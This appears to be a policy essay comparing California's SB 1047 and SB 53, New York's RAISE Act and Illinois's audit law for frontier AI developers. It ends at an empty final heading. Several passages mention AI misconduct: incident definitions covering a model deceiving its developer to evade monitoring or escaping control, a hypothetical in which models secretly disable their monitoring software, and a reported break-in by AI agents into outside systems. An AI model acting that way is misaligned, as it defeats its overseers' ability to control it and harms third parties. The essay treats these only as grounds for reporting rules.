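Representative Zoe Lofgren of California, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, argued against the bill on scientific grounds in a letter published by the House Science Committee Democrats (2024). She wrote that the tests needed to decide whether a model could cause critical harm did not yet exist, and that the bill neglected existing harms such as discrimination and deepfakes. She was also concerned about the bill's effect on open models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to run, because many small companies build on them.

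Eight House Democrats from California, including Lofgren and Anna Eshoo, asked Newsom to veto the bill if it passed. The Los Angeles Times' *AI safety bill passes California Legislature* (2024) reported that Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the House, called it "more harmful than helpful". After the amendments, Lofgren and Eshoo (2024) praised the new public reporting but still opposed the bill. They argued that restricting open models in California would achieve little, since anyone could publish the same model from another state. They also feared that the few regulated companies would come to influence their regulators. The bill partly guarded against this by barring anyone with a financial interest in a regulated company from the board.

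### Checking the claims against the text

Before the August amendments, Lofgren wrote that the bill required a "kill switch" that would let a developer turn off a model at any time, so no entrepreneur would dare to build on one. In the final text, a full shutdown covers training and the models that the developer controls, so it would not have reached a company running its own downloaded copy of an open model. A shutdown could still have cut off companies that rent access to a model on the developer's servers, but the developer can cut off those customers anyway.

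Her claim that developers would be liable for other people's misuse was partly right. The duty of care extended to modified copies of a model, even those outside the developer's control, so a developer that published weights had to consider whether someone might strip out the safeguards. But the developer would be liable only if it had been careless. The definitions also, oddly, favoured open developers, because a fine-tuned copy counted as a "derivative" only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million, and removing safeguards usually costs far less. A court might still have found that the original model had materially enabled the harm. The bill would have created a real legal risk for developers of the most powerful open models, but not for developers of most of the open models that small firms use.

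The bill required companies to "consider" guidance that had yet to be written. Lofgren was wrong to claim that they had to adhere to it, but her broader complaint about missing standards was sound, and the timetable made the problem worse. Audits were to begin in January 2026, but the agency had until January 2027 to issue the rules for them. The first auditors might have had to judge "reasonable care" with little guidance beyond the statute.

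Opponents also predicted that companies would leave California or stop releasing models there. Lofgren's letter and the eight members' letter contain the same sentence about this "real risk", and OpenAI quoted it from Lofgren, so these are one warning repeated rather than three separate ones. Lofgren's example was Meta's decision to withhold some models from Europe, which is some evidence for the second prediction. Moving a headquarters would have achieved less, because the bill's definition of a developer did not depend on where the company was based.

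Wiener's description of the bill as "light touch" fits the duty to write a protocol, since the leading companies already had protocols, but it doesn't fit the whole bill. SB 1047 also required annual audits and checks on cloud customers, and it banned the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk. The blogger thezvi's summary of most of the bill as a duty to have a policy, disclose it and follow it leaves these out. The Seoul commitments let each company decide which risks were intolerable, whereas under SB 1047 a court could have disagreed with the company's judgment.

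### Newsom's objections

In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) vetoed the bill but accepted part of its supporters' case. He agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a catastrophe, and said safety protocols "must be adopted". He also rejected OpenAI's main argument, writing that a California-only approach "may well be warranted", especially if Congress did nothing.

Newsom objected to the bill's threshold, writing that a law aimed only at the largest models could give the public a "false sense of security" because smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous. The bill's text supports his objection. SB 1047 had no equivalent to the much lower threshold that Biden's executive order set for models trained on biological data. The Government Operations Agency could change the compute figure but not the $100 million minimum training cost, so it could not have extended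 the law to dangerous models that cost less to train. The legislature could have fixed this by adding a second threshold.

His other criticism was that the bill ignored how people would use a model and applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions". This criticism is weaker because the same model can summarise emails and help plan a cyberattack, and its developer does not know during training which of these customers will want. The EU's first draft of the AI Act also regulated AI by its use and had run into the same problem. In addition, SB 1047's main costs applied once per model, not for each harmless use.

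According to his office, Senator Scott Wiener complained that Newsom had faulted the bill both for going too far and for not going far enough. The two criticisms are compatible if the aim is a law based on actual risk. But such a law would require someone to measure the risk of many models, large and small, and Newsom did not say who would do this.

Newsom asked for more evidence, including an "empirical trajectory analysis" of AI systems and their capabilities, but did not define the phrase. When he vetoed the bill, he also announced that a group of experts would help the state. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which the group later produced, lists its leaders as Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and Jennifer Tour Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley. Experts can improve on guesswork, but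 AI companies hold some of the best evidence, and SB 1047 would have given the state part of it through test records and incident reports.

### Why he vetoed it

The simplest explanation is that Newsom meant what he wrote. *Comparative Global AI Regulation* (2024) notes that he signed 17 other AI bills in the month before the veto, so he was not against regulating AI in general. But his objection to compute thresholds can't have been absolute, since SB 53, which he signed a year later, uses the same 10^26 figure. He may have accepted such a threshold for SB 53's lighter duties while rejecting it for SB 1047's.

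Lobbying is the other common explanation. Some of the state's largest companies and senior members of Newsom's own party did put pressure on him, and he opened his message by noting that California is home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. The message also shares a phrase, "guard against demonstrable risks to public safety", with Lofgren's letter. His staff may have taken it from the letter or from a source she also used. Even if they took it from the letter, that would show only that someone in his office had read it. Newsom also rejected the argument, made by Lofgren, Eshoo and OpenAI, for leaving the matter to Washington. The opponents' scientific objections seem to have influenced him more than their constitutional ones, if they influenced him at all.

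Timing may have contributed to the veto. No existing model exceeded the cost threshold and federal guidance was on the way, so a year's delay could have seemed low-risk. Newsom called the technology "still in its infancy" and cited the work of the US AI Safety Institute, which fits this reading. He may also have wanted to avoid a fight with the industry weeks before the November 2024 elections, but the only evidence for this is the date of the veto.

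The legislature could have overridden the veto with a two-thirds vote in each house. The bill had passed the Senate with 30 of 40 votes, enough for an override, but its 48 of 80 votes in the Assembly were six short.

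## From the veto to a signed law: California's SB 53, 2025

The legislature did not override the veto, and Wiener started again with Senate Bill 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047. The law requires the largest developers to publish how they manage severe risks, follow what they have published, and report serious incidents to the state. It does not ban the release of dangerous models or require outside audits. A report by the experts whom Newsom had asked for help came out between the two bills.

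### How the experts answered the demand for evidence

The expert group published a draft in March 2025, received more than 60 responses, and released the final version of *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* on 17 June. The report took no position on any bill. Newsom had wanted regulation to rest on an "empirical trajectory analysis", which opponents of regulation could have read as a reason to wait for actual harm. The group also accepted simulations, adversarial tests of models and comparisons with earlier technologies as evidence, pointing out that people can predict the damage from a nuclear weapon without watching one explode.

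The group borrowed the idea of an "evidence dilemma" that governments face from an international scientific report led by Yoshua Bengio. A rule based on thin evidence may prove useless, but by the time the evidence is strong, it may be too late to prevent the harm. The group's solution was for the first rules to require developers to disclose their tests and report accidents, so that legislators would have more evidence when they next decided.

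Some new evidence had appeared since the veto. OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94 percent of expert virologists on one test. In May 2025 Anthropic could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 could help people with basic technical training make weapons, so it added safeguards it had designed for models with that ability. These findings weakened Newsom's description of the technology as still in its infancy, though they came largely from the companies' own tests and concern what models can do, not harm that anyone has done with them.

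### Lessons from the internet, tobacco and oil

The first historical comparison is with the internet, whose early designers built it for a small community of people who trusted one another. In 1988 a graduate student, Robert Tappan Morris, released a program meant to count the connected machines. It copied itself out of control and compromised 5 to 10 percent of them within a day. A court convicted Morris, but the weaknesses he had exposed remained, and they became harder to fix as more people depended on the network.

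In the tobacco and oil cases, companies knew more than the public. Tobacco companies confirmed in private that smoking was harmful while paying for campaigns to cast doubt on the science. The first federal rule, in 1966, required only a one-line warning on each packet, and weak federal regulation displaced stronger state efforts. A study for the American Petroleum Institute predicted in 1968 that carbon dioxide levels could rise by a quarter by 2000 and warned of melting ice caps. Energy companies later modelled global warming quite accurately but stressed the uncertainty in public.

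The group drew the principle of "trust but verify" from these cases. It argued that governments should rely on developers' expertise, since developers know their models best, but that independent people should be able to check developers' claims. The group also gave examples of regulation that had left an industry healthy, including building codes and seat belts. American cars have had to carry seat belts since 1968, and this has not made them less useful. In 1984, 65 percent of Americans still opposed laws requiring people to wear them.

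Some respondents objected that AI companies publish safety frameworks and test results, which makes them more cooperative than tobacco or oil companies. The group accepted that the companies' motives may differ. A more serious problem is that the danger turned out to be real in all three main cases, so the cases can't show how often early warnings prove wrong or what is lost by acting on them. They do show that companies sometimes hide evidence of harm, which is a good argument for mandatory disclosure but a much weaker one for banning a product.

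The group also warned that the opportunity to govern AI well "may not remain open indefinitely". Kingdon's policy windows close for political reasons. The internet case adds a technical reason, since a technology becomes hard to redesign once much of society depends on it. Legislators could therefore still be paying attention to AI after the easiest time to make it safer has passed.

### What the group advised

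A legislature can decide which developers to cover based on the company itself, the cost of its model, the model's test results or the model's effects on the public. The group compared these options on when the developer would know the figure, how easy it would be to measure, and whether an outsider could verify it. Verification matters because companies that decide for themselves whether a law covers them may conclude that it doesn't, as happened with an earlier AI rule in New York.

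Training compute does well on these tests but is a poor guide to risk, so the group, like Heim and Koessler, suggested it only as a first filter. It was more sceptical of thresholds based on company size, because a small company can build a risky model, and it gave China's DeepSeek as an example. Thresholds based on a model's dangerous capabilities or number of users would fit the purpose better, but experts had not agreed which capability tests to trust, and developers who publish a model's weights often don't know who uses them. The group wanted lawmakers to provide a way to replace the metric as well as the threshold's value.

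The group cited an index that scored major developers on how much they disclosed in 2024. They averaged 47 percent for information about risks, 31 percent for measures against those risks, and 15 percent for their models' effects after release. The group wanted more openness about safety, security, testing, training data and use. Developers can disclose only what they know, so it also favoured a safe harbour, meaning legal protection for outside researchers who test models in the public interest. Many companies' terms of service prohibited such research.

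The group recommended requiring developers to report incidents and letting users report them voluntarily. It advised defining incidents narrowly at first, so that trivial reports would not bury the important ones, and reviewing the definition regularly to widen it. Whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report illegal acts. Releasing a model in breach of the company's own safety policy might be dangerous but legal, so the group suggested that lawmakers consider protecting a wider range of reports.

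### What SB 53 requires

Wiener amended SB 53 in July 2025 to include many of these ideas. MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* suggested that the experts' report may have given him the go-ahead. The final text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), covers anyone who has trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, or has started training one and intends to use that many. The total includes any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning by the developer, which closes the fine-tuning gap in SB 1047's definition.

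A frontier developer has additional duties as a "large frontier developer" if it and its affiliates had combined revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

Most of the duties concern "catastrophic risk". This is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have done one of the following:

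- given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carried out a cyberattack, murder, assault, extortion or theft without meaningful human oversight;
- escaped the control of its developer or user.

The definition's wording on oversight seems to leave out cyberattacks that a criminal directs using a model as a tool, whereas SB 1047 covered damaging attacks on critical infrastructure whether or not a human was in charge.

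**Frameworks.** A large developer must write, publish and follow a safety framework. The framework must cover subjects including how the developer sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, reduces risks, uses outside assessors, protects unreleased model weights and manages risks from using its own models internally. The Act does not prescribe how developers must do these things. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), they have to explain "whether and how" they manage catastrophic risk. A developer could apparently comply with the clause on outside assessors by stating that it uses none.

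The developer must review its framework every year and publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. It does not need anyone's approval for these changes, so it can lawfully delete a promise to pause development if it publishes its reasons.

**Transparency reports.** Every frontier developer must publish basic facts about a new model, such as its intended uses and any restrictions, before or when it releases the model. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results, and the extent of outside evaluators' involvement. Developers can meet these requirements with a system card, the document that leading companies already publish with a new model.

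**Internal use.** Large developers must send the Office of Emergency Services (OES), a state agency, summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. They must do this every three months unless they set another reasonable schedule. This gives the state some information about models that a company uses but never releases.

**Incidents.** Every frontier developer must report a critical safety incident to OES within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. Four kinds of event count:

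- unauthorised access to model weights, or their theft or alteration, that results in death or injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised;
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury;
- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

Only the last of these covers a near miss. If thieves copy a model's weights and nobody is hurt, the developer does not have to report it, even though the thieves can then run the model. SB 1047 would have required the developer to report the theft itself within 72 hours.

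The Act protects whistleblowing employees whose job involves assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They can report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the Act, to the attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company. If an employee shows that a report contributed to the company's retaliation, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way without the report. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for reports. The Act does not protect contractors, whom SB 1047 would have protected.

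**Penalties.** The attorney general can sue a large developer for up to $1 million per violation if it fails to publish or send a required document, makes a materially false statement about its risks, fails to report an incident, or doesn't follow its own framework. For a company just above the revenue threshold, $1 million is 0.2 percent of annual revenue. Business groups called the penalty excessive for "a possible paperwork error" and asked for 60 days to correct mistakes.

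### Two developers above the compute threshold

Suppose two invented companies, Alder and Birch, have each trained a model with 2 × 10^26 operations. Alder had revenue of $3 billion last year, while Birch had $80 million and depends on its investors.

Alder promises in its published framework that an outside laboratory will test each new model for its ability to help with biological weapons, but it skips the test to meet a launch date. The attorney general can seek a penalty even if the model turns out to be harmless. Birch needs no framework, so it can release its model without such a test as long as it publishes the basic facts.

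Both companies then keep a stronger model in-house for six months to help their engineers. Alder sends OES two summaries of its risk assessments, but Birch doesn't have to send anything.

During those months, each model secretly disables some of the software that monitors it, outside any test and in a way that demonstrates a materially higher catastrophic risk. Both companies must report this within 15 days. If Alder does not, it faces a penalty of up to $1 million. Birch would also break the law by not reporting, but the penalty clause covers only large developers, so the attorney general would need another legal basis to punish it. The Act would protect a safety employee at either company from retaliation for reporting the breach.

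If Birch earns $600 million this year, it becomes a large developer on 1 January. Until then, the state has very little information about a model that may be as dangerous as Alder's. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups made the same objection to the bill, quoting the expert group's warning about DeepSeek.

### SB 1047 and SB 53 compared

| | SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | SB 53, signed in 2025 |
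|---|---|---|
| Whom does it cover? | Developers of models above 10^26 operations and $100 million in training cost, some companies that fine-tune them, and operators of large computing clusters | Developers of models above 10^26 operations, with most duties only for those above $500 million in revenue |
| What triggers the duties? | Training, internal use, release and incidents | Mainly release, internal use and incidents; large developers need a framework at all times |
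| What must a developer do? | Adopt a safety protocol, be able to shut the model down, test it, and withhold it if an unreasonable risk remains | Publish and follow a framework, publish a report on each new model, and report incidents |
| Which standard applies? | Reasonable care, as a court judges it | The developer's own framework |
| Who checks? | An independent auditor every year, and the attorney general | OES reviews incident reports and the attorney general can sue |
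| What follows a failure? | Up to 10 percent of the cost of training compute, or 30 percent for later violations, after harm or an imminent threat; court orders | Up to $1 million per violation, for large developers only |

The most important difference is the standard companies must meet. Under SB 1047, a court could have found a company's precautions inadequate even if the company had followed its protocol exactly, whereas a company complies with SB 53 by following its own framework, even a weak one. SB 53 is stricter in one respect, because a large developer can be penalized for a missing document, while SB 1047's main penalties required harm or an imminent threat.

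SB 53 moved further from the experts' advice as it went through the Assembly. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, an earlier version required annual outside audits starting in 2030, a date chosen to give the young auditing industry time to grow. The September amendments removed the audits, raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. They also took away the attorney general's power to adjust which developers the law covers. The Department of Technology will instead send the legislature recommended changes each year.

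The Act has no safe harbour for outside researchers either. It therefore puts far more weight on trusting developers than on verifying their claims.

### Why this bill became law

SB 53 ran into difficulty later in the process than SB 1047 had. The Senate passed it 37–0 before Wiener added the disclosure duties. Plural Policy's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025) dates that vote to 28 May. When the bill returned to the Senate on 13 September, the vote was 29–8, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025). By then the sponsors could present the contested parts as the work of the governor's own experts.

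Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action sponsored both bills, and the Secure AI Project replaced the Center for AI Safety Action Fund as the third sponsor. The registered supporters included the state's labour federation, the University of California and groups concerned with children's use of technology. Such a coalition is harder for a governor to dismiss than one of mainly AI safety groups.

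Anthropic, which had cautiously endorsed SB 1047, fully supported SB 53. In its letter, the company praised disclosure as an alternative to the earlier bill's "prescriptive technical mandates" and said that the duties matched what it and several competitors already did. It argued that without a law, competition could push companies to cut back on safety and disclosure. Anthropic also stood to gain from a law that made its rivals bear costs it already bore, though that does not make its argument wrong.

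The opposition was somewhat milder this time. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress opposed the bill outright, but the California Chamber of Commerce and the two technology trade groups opposed it unless Wiener amended it further.

By September 2025 the Trump administration had revoked the executive order OpenAI had cited against SB 1047 and was discouraging state AI laws, as IAPP's *With SB 53 California puts AI disclosure requirements on the map* notes. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* reports that Newsom's signing statement stressed California's role "in the absence of a comprehensive federal framework". The Office of the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025) also presented the Act as good for innovation.

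Newsom had objected that SB 1047 left out smaller models, but SB 53 leaves them out too. In the bill's findings, the legislature says only that they may need another law in future. The biggest change was in how much the law required of companies, though the experts' report may also have made a bill politically easier to sign.

### The first year

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. The public disclosures were fairly easy for the largest companies, because their existing system cards could count as transparency reports. The more revealing documents, incident reports and internal-use summaries, go to the state and are exempt from California's public records law. OES's first anonymised figures on incidents and the attorney general's first figures on whistleblower reports are not due until 1 January 2027, a year after the Act took effect.

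Enforcement is also hard to judge from outside. The attorney general can obtain a penalty only by suing, and a company that quietly corrects its documents after a complaint may never be sued. So a lack of lawsuits would be weak evidence that companies are complying.

Outsiders can compare a company's published framework with its reports on individual models, but those reports are summaries, and the company may redact trade secrets and security details. The wording of a framework can also decide a dispute, because a hypothetical promise to test "where appropriate" would be much harder to break than a promise to run a named test before every release. SB 53 penalises companies for breaking their frameworks but not for writing vague ones, which gives them a reason to promise less.

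*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a November report for the Carnegie Endowment with Scott Singer as lead writer, presents SB 53 as a critical first step and notes that New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks. It treats several basic questions as open, including which companies the policy should cover, how detailed frameworks should be, and how officials should sort through incident information. Its assessment is not entirely independent, since Singer and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar worked on both the 2025 expert report and this one, Cuéllar has since joined Anthropic, and another contributor now works at OES.

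The Carnegie report identifies three areas that need more work, one of which is California's system for evaluating models. SB 53 did not create a team of state testers or require the use of outside ones, so officials reading a company's summary have little to compare it with.

The state also needs enough information about serious incidents. During the Act's first year, models broke into outside systems, as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face in July. A break-in like this, without deaths, injuries or a billion dollars in damage, is a critical safety incident only if it meets the test for deceiving the developer. The experts had recommended starting with a narrow definition and expected officials to widen it as they learned, but under SB 53 only the legislature can widen it.

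The remaining need concerns recursive self-improvement, in which AI does all AI research and each system helps build a better one. Much of this would happen inside companies, where SB 53 relies on the developer's framework and periodic summaries. A quarterly summary may be enough for a model that changes little but could be badly out of date if capabilities rose sharply within weeks.

### Whether to wait for better evidence

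People who want lawmakers to learn about frontier AI before writing prescriptive rules see SB 53 as the right way to begin. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a right-leaning think tank, argues that mandatory transparency suits a technology that changes faster than prescriptive rules can. Disclosure rules stay useful longer than required tests because companies can report on new tests as they develop them.

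Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell warned in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) that demands for evidence can become a reason for doing nothing. If regulators may act only on strong evidence, they will neglect risks that are new or hard to measure. The tobacco and fossil fuel industries used such demands to delay regulation. Casper and his coauthors still value evidence, and they argue that the first aim of regulation should be to help people find and study the risks, which is close to what the California experts recommended. Both groups object to treating missing evidence as proof of safety, especially when companies control much of the information.

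Others think that even modest early laws are a mistake. Dickinson and Frazier (2025) argue in *How Not to Embarrass the Future*, published the day after Newsom signed SB 53, that statutes are "sticky" because companies reorganise around them, compliance work creates groups with an interest in keeping them, and inertia preserves even bad ones. A large state's rules can also spread. California's furniture flammability standard in effect became a national one, and put potentially toxic flame retardants into homes across the country before people understood the health risks.

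If legislators insist on acting, Dickinson and Frazier want three safeguards: an expiry date, a delayed start until the government can enforce the law, and a required review of whether the law worked. SB 53 includes only part of the third. The state must review the Act's definitions every year and publish figures on incidents, but it does not have to find out whether the Act has reduced risk.

They would prefer to leave most problems to the courts, which can apply familiar ideas such as negligence and defective design to new technology. Lawsuits also reveal facts that no legislator could have predicted. Litigation works reasonably well when an AI product injures someone who can then sue, but it is poorly suited to prevention. The tobacco litigation, for example, took decades to expose what the companies knew. The two approaches can also support each other, since a court can compare a company's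 conduct with a published framework after an accident.

The warning that statutes are hard to undo is stronger against SB 1047 than against SB 53. A mistaken ban can keep useful models off the market for years, but the main harm from a mistaken disclosure rule is some wasted staff time. Casper and his co-authors' concern about delay is harder for SB 53's supporters to answer. The Act requires officials to collect evidence, but it does not specify what findings would justify stricter duties or require the legislature to respond to them.

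## From disclosure to outside audits: New York, Illinois and California, 2025 to 2026

In June 2025, New York's legislature passed a stricter bill than California's SB 53, which Newsom signed three months later. Governor Kathy Hochul then negotiated changes that replaced most of the New York bill with California's text. In 2026, Illinois copied much of both laws and added a requirement for yearly outside audits, which California's legislature had removed from SB 53.

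### New York's first version

State senator Andrew Gounardes wrote the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which passed the Senate on 12 June 2025. In the New York State Senate's *Sen. Gounardes’ AI Safety Bill Passes the State Senate* (2025), he compared the bill's safeguards to seat belts and airbags.

The bill resembled SB 1047 more than SB 53. Developers would have had to write a safety protocol, publish a redacted copy and show the attorney general the full version on request. Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* lists two duties beyond disclosure: keeping test records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests, and having appropriate safeguards against an unreasonable risk of "critical harm". MultiState's *New York's AI Safety Bill Faces Uncertain Fate* describes this harm as 100 serious injuries or a billion dollars in damage, and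 says developers could not release a model they had determined would create such a risk. By that description, a developer that sincerely underestimated its model's risk would not have broken the ban, though it might still have broken the duty to have safeguards.

### What Hochul signed

A New York governor can agree to sign a bill on condition that the legislature amends it soon afterwards. Berman and Oberfield (2025), in *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation*, describe Hochul as an active user of this procedure, which gives her an alternative to a veto. She signed the RAISE Act on these terms in December 2025. The legislature passed the promised changes early in 2026, and she signed them on 27 March, according to BillSponsor's *New York Senate Bill 8828*.

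The amending act repeals the entire first version and replaces it with a new one (New York State Senate, 2026). MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* describes what the first version covered, and IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* describes the penalties it set.

| | Passed in June 2025 | As amended in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
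| Coverage | Models above 10^26 operations and $100 million in computing costs | Models above 10^26 operations, with most duties only for developers above $500 million in revenue |
| Dangerous models | No release if the risk of critical harm is unreasonable | No ban |
| Safeguards | Appropriate to prevent unreasonable risk | Whatever the developer's own framework promises |
| Test results | Records that let outsiders repeat the tests | Published summaries |
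| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours, or 24 hours for imminent danger |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million, then $30 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million |

New York thus scaled back its proposal within a single bill, in the same way California had over two bills. Its definitions of catastrophic risk and critical safety incident now match California's.

In some respects New York's law is weaker than SB 53. The Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) notes that New York's law has no whistleblower protections, exempts universities, and applies only to models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York. The geographical limit makes little difference to a chatbot that New Yorkers can use online. But the Act would not cover a model that a company trains and uses only in California, so it would not address the danger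 from that internal use.

### An office and a register

New York went further than California on enforcement. California sends incident reports to an emergency services agency that has many other jobs. New York's law creates an office for the RAISE Act inside the Department of Financial Services, the state's bank and insurance regulator. The office can write rules to implement the Act and consider new reporting or publication duties if these would make models safer or developers more open. California's legislature would have to pass a new law to do the same. The New York office's power to consider new duties covers only information, so the office does not seem able to restore the ban on release.

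Every large developer must also file a disclosure statement listing its addresses, contact people and owners. A private company must name everyone who holds 5 percent or more of it. Developers must renew the statement at least every two years and share the cost of running the office. A large developer without a current statement may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York.

The Act gives the office no power to refuse a statement on the ground that a model is dangerous, so the filing requirement is not a licence. The penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day, or $365,000 over a full year, which is less than 0.1 percent of revenue for even the smallest company that has to file.

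The state opened a registration portal in November 2026, and companies must register by 1 January 2027, when the Act takes effect. The Paypers reports that the new office is called Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity, and Trust (DIGIT), and that a spokesperson would not explain how the state would act against companies that fail to register. Hochul also launched a research centre at Binghamton University, with $55 million in donations and capital, to evaluate advanced AI systems and help DIGIT review companies' frameworks. The Act does not entitle the centre to test unreleased models, so it will need the companies' consent to do so.

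### How the Illinois bill passed

Illinois's Senate Bill 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, met little resistance. The Senate passed it in May 2026 by 52 votes to 5, according to *Illinois advances AI safety bill with new oversight requirements*. Carahsoft's *Illinois SB 315 Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026), a brief from a technology vendor, gives the House vote as 110–0. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* describes the bill's sponsorship as broadly bipartisan. After Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July, the Senate's Republican minority published its own summary of the new law's standards. A supporter quoted in the Daily Herald said the alternative was to let "a handful of actors" escape accountability while ordinary people bore the costs.

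SB 1047 had split California's Democrats two years earlier. One likely reason Illinois was different is that most of its bill's text was no longer new. Companies already had to comply with SB 53 and were preparing for New York's version, so Illinois legislators could act without requiring much that they weren't already doing. DLA Piper (2026) finds the three laws very similar in scope and substance, apart from the audits.

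### How the Illinois audit works

From 1 January 2028, every large frontier developer must hire an outside auditor once a year. A company that crosses the revenue threshold later has 90 days before the duty applies. The requirement to have a safety framework starts on the same date, but incident reporting and registration start a year earlier.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, as enrolled, sets few conditions for auditors. They need demonstrated competence, including experience employing or contracting with people who have technical expertise in frontier model safety. The auditor and the company can't have a financial interest in each other, and the fee can't depend on the result. But the company still chooses and pays the auditor. It can also hire the same firm every year, so an auditor that wants another contract has a reason to be lenient.

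The auditor has a right to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the company has published. To protect secrets, the company may require the auditor to read the materials on its premises and may restrict note-taking and copying. These precautions make sense for files that would help someone steal a model, but they make it harder for a second person to check the auditor's work.

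The auditor's report must state whether the company has "substantially complied" with its duties on frameworks, public reports, internal-use summaries and honest statements. It must also describe any material deviation, assess the company's internal controls, and explain what the auditor examined and how. The lead auditor signs it. Incident reporting is in a different section of the Act, so the auditor doesn't have to check whether the company reported every incident, except where the company's framework covers incident reporting.

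Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to both the attorney general and the Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security. Both can ask for access to the report, but the Act again includes the words "with redactions". Another clause exempts unredacted reports held by officials from public-records requests, which suggests the drafters expected officials to obtain some. The attorney general may need a court to decide whether officials can see unredacted reports.

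A company that skips the audit faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million, or $3 million for a later violation, and only the attorney general can sue. An unfavourable report is not a violation by itself, and the company doesn't have to follow the auditor's recommendations. The audit mainly provides evidence of other violations. Skipping a test that the company promised in its framework is illegal in both Illinois and California, but California's attorney general would have to learn of it from a whistleblower or the company's own documents. In Illinois, an auditor with access to the internal records should find the missing test and has to report it.

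### California's auditor laws

On 9 September 2026 Newsom signed two laws on AI auditors. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that Senate Bill 813 sets criteria for designating independent AI verification organizations. Assembly Bill 1405 requires the state's Government Operations Agency to set up a register of AI auditors by 1 January 2029. From that date, only registered auditors may carry out a "covered AI audit", meaning an assessment of the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law.

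California has chosen to regulate AI auditors, although SB 53 doesn't require frontier developers to hire one. Regulating auditors first would let the state add an audit requirement later without having to find out who is qualified. But without that requirement, auditors have less work from which to gain experience.

OpenAI, which had opposed SB 1047, supported both bills and urged Congress to adopt mandatory national safety requirements based on models' capabilities. The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed both bills. It argued that California would further fragment AI rules by creating its own auditing and standards regime while national and international standards were still developing.

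The complaint about fragmentation has some force, since an auditor who works for one company in several states could end up with several registrations. The complaint about timing is weaker as an objection to a register, because the state can check an auditor's independence and qualifications before anyone agrees how to test a model for dangerous capabilities. The lack of agreed tests is a much better objection to relying on the auditor's conclusions.

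### Auditing without a standard

Illinois auditors must follow generally accepted auditing standards and best practices. These standards help auditors plan their work and gather and document evidence, but they don't establish how thoroughly a developer should test a frontier model. Suppose a company's framework promises to "assess dangerous cyber capabilities before release", and the company gives its model one short test without tools. Auditors could disagree about whether such a limited test fulfills the promise, and the Act has no rule that would settle the disagreement.

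An earlier version of SB 53 would have delayed audits until 2030 to give the auditing profession time to develop. Illinois starts two years sooner. The audit reports may help standards emerge, since each auditor must disclose its methods and others can compare them. Even without a technical standard, an auditor can find that a test never took place or that a published statement contradicts the company's records.

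The greater danger is that the public will take a favourable report as proof that a model is safe. PYMNTS's *Illinois Governor Signs AI Safety Law Requiring Yearly LLM Audits* (2026) made a similar mistake two days after the signing by stating that the law forces companies to prove their most powerful systems safe before release. Auditors check once a year, regardless of the release schedule, whether a company did what it promised.

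In May 2026 Gounardes introduced two bills that would address much of this problem in New York. One (New York State Senate, 2026) would require the state's AI office to set minimum standards for safety frameworks by July 2028, strict enough to "prevent unreasonable levels of catastrophic risk", and to review them every year. An auditor could then find that a company had followed its own framework but still broken the law.

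His other bill (New York State Senate, 2026) would require yearly verification by an outside body. The verifier would report where a framework was too vague to check and whether the company's redactions were justified. Officials could read the whole report. From 2029, companies could hire only state-accredited verifiers, and the state could stop a verifier's staff from moving straight to a job with a developer. Both bills went to a Senate committee, and in November The Paypers still listed Illinois as the only state requiring audits.

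If the present dates hold, companies could be hiring auditors under the Illinois law for up to a year before California's register opens.

### One incident in three states

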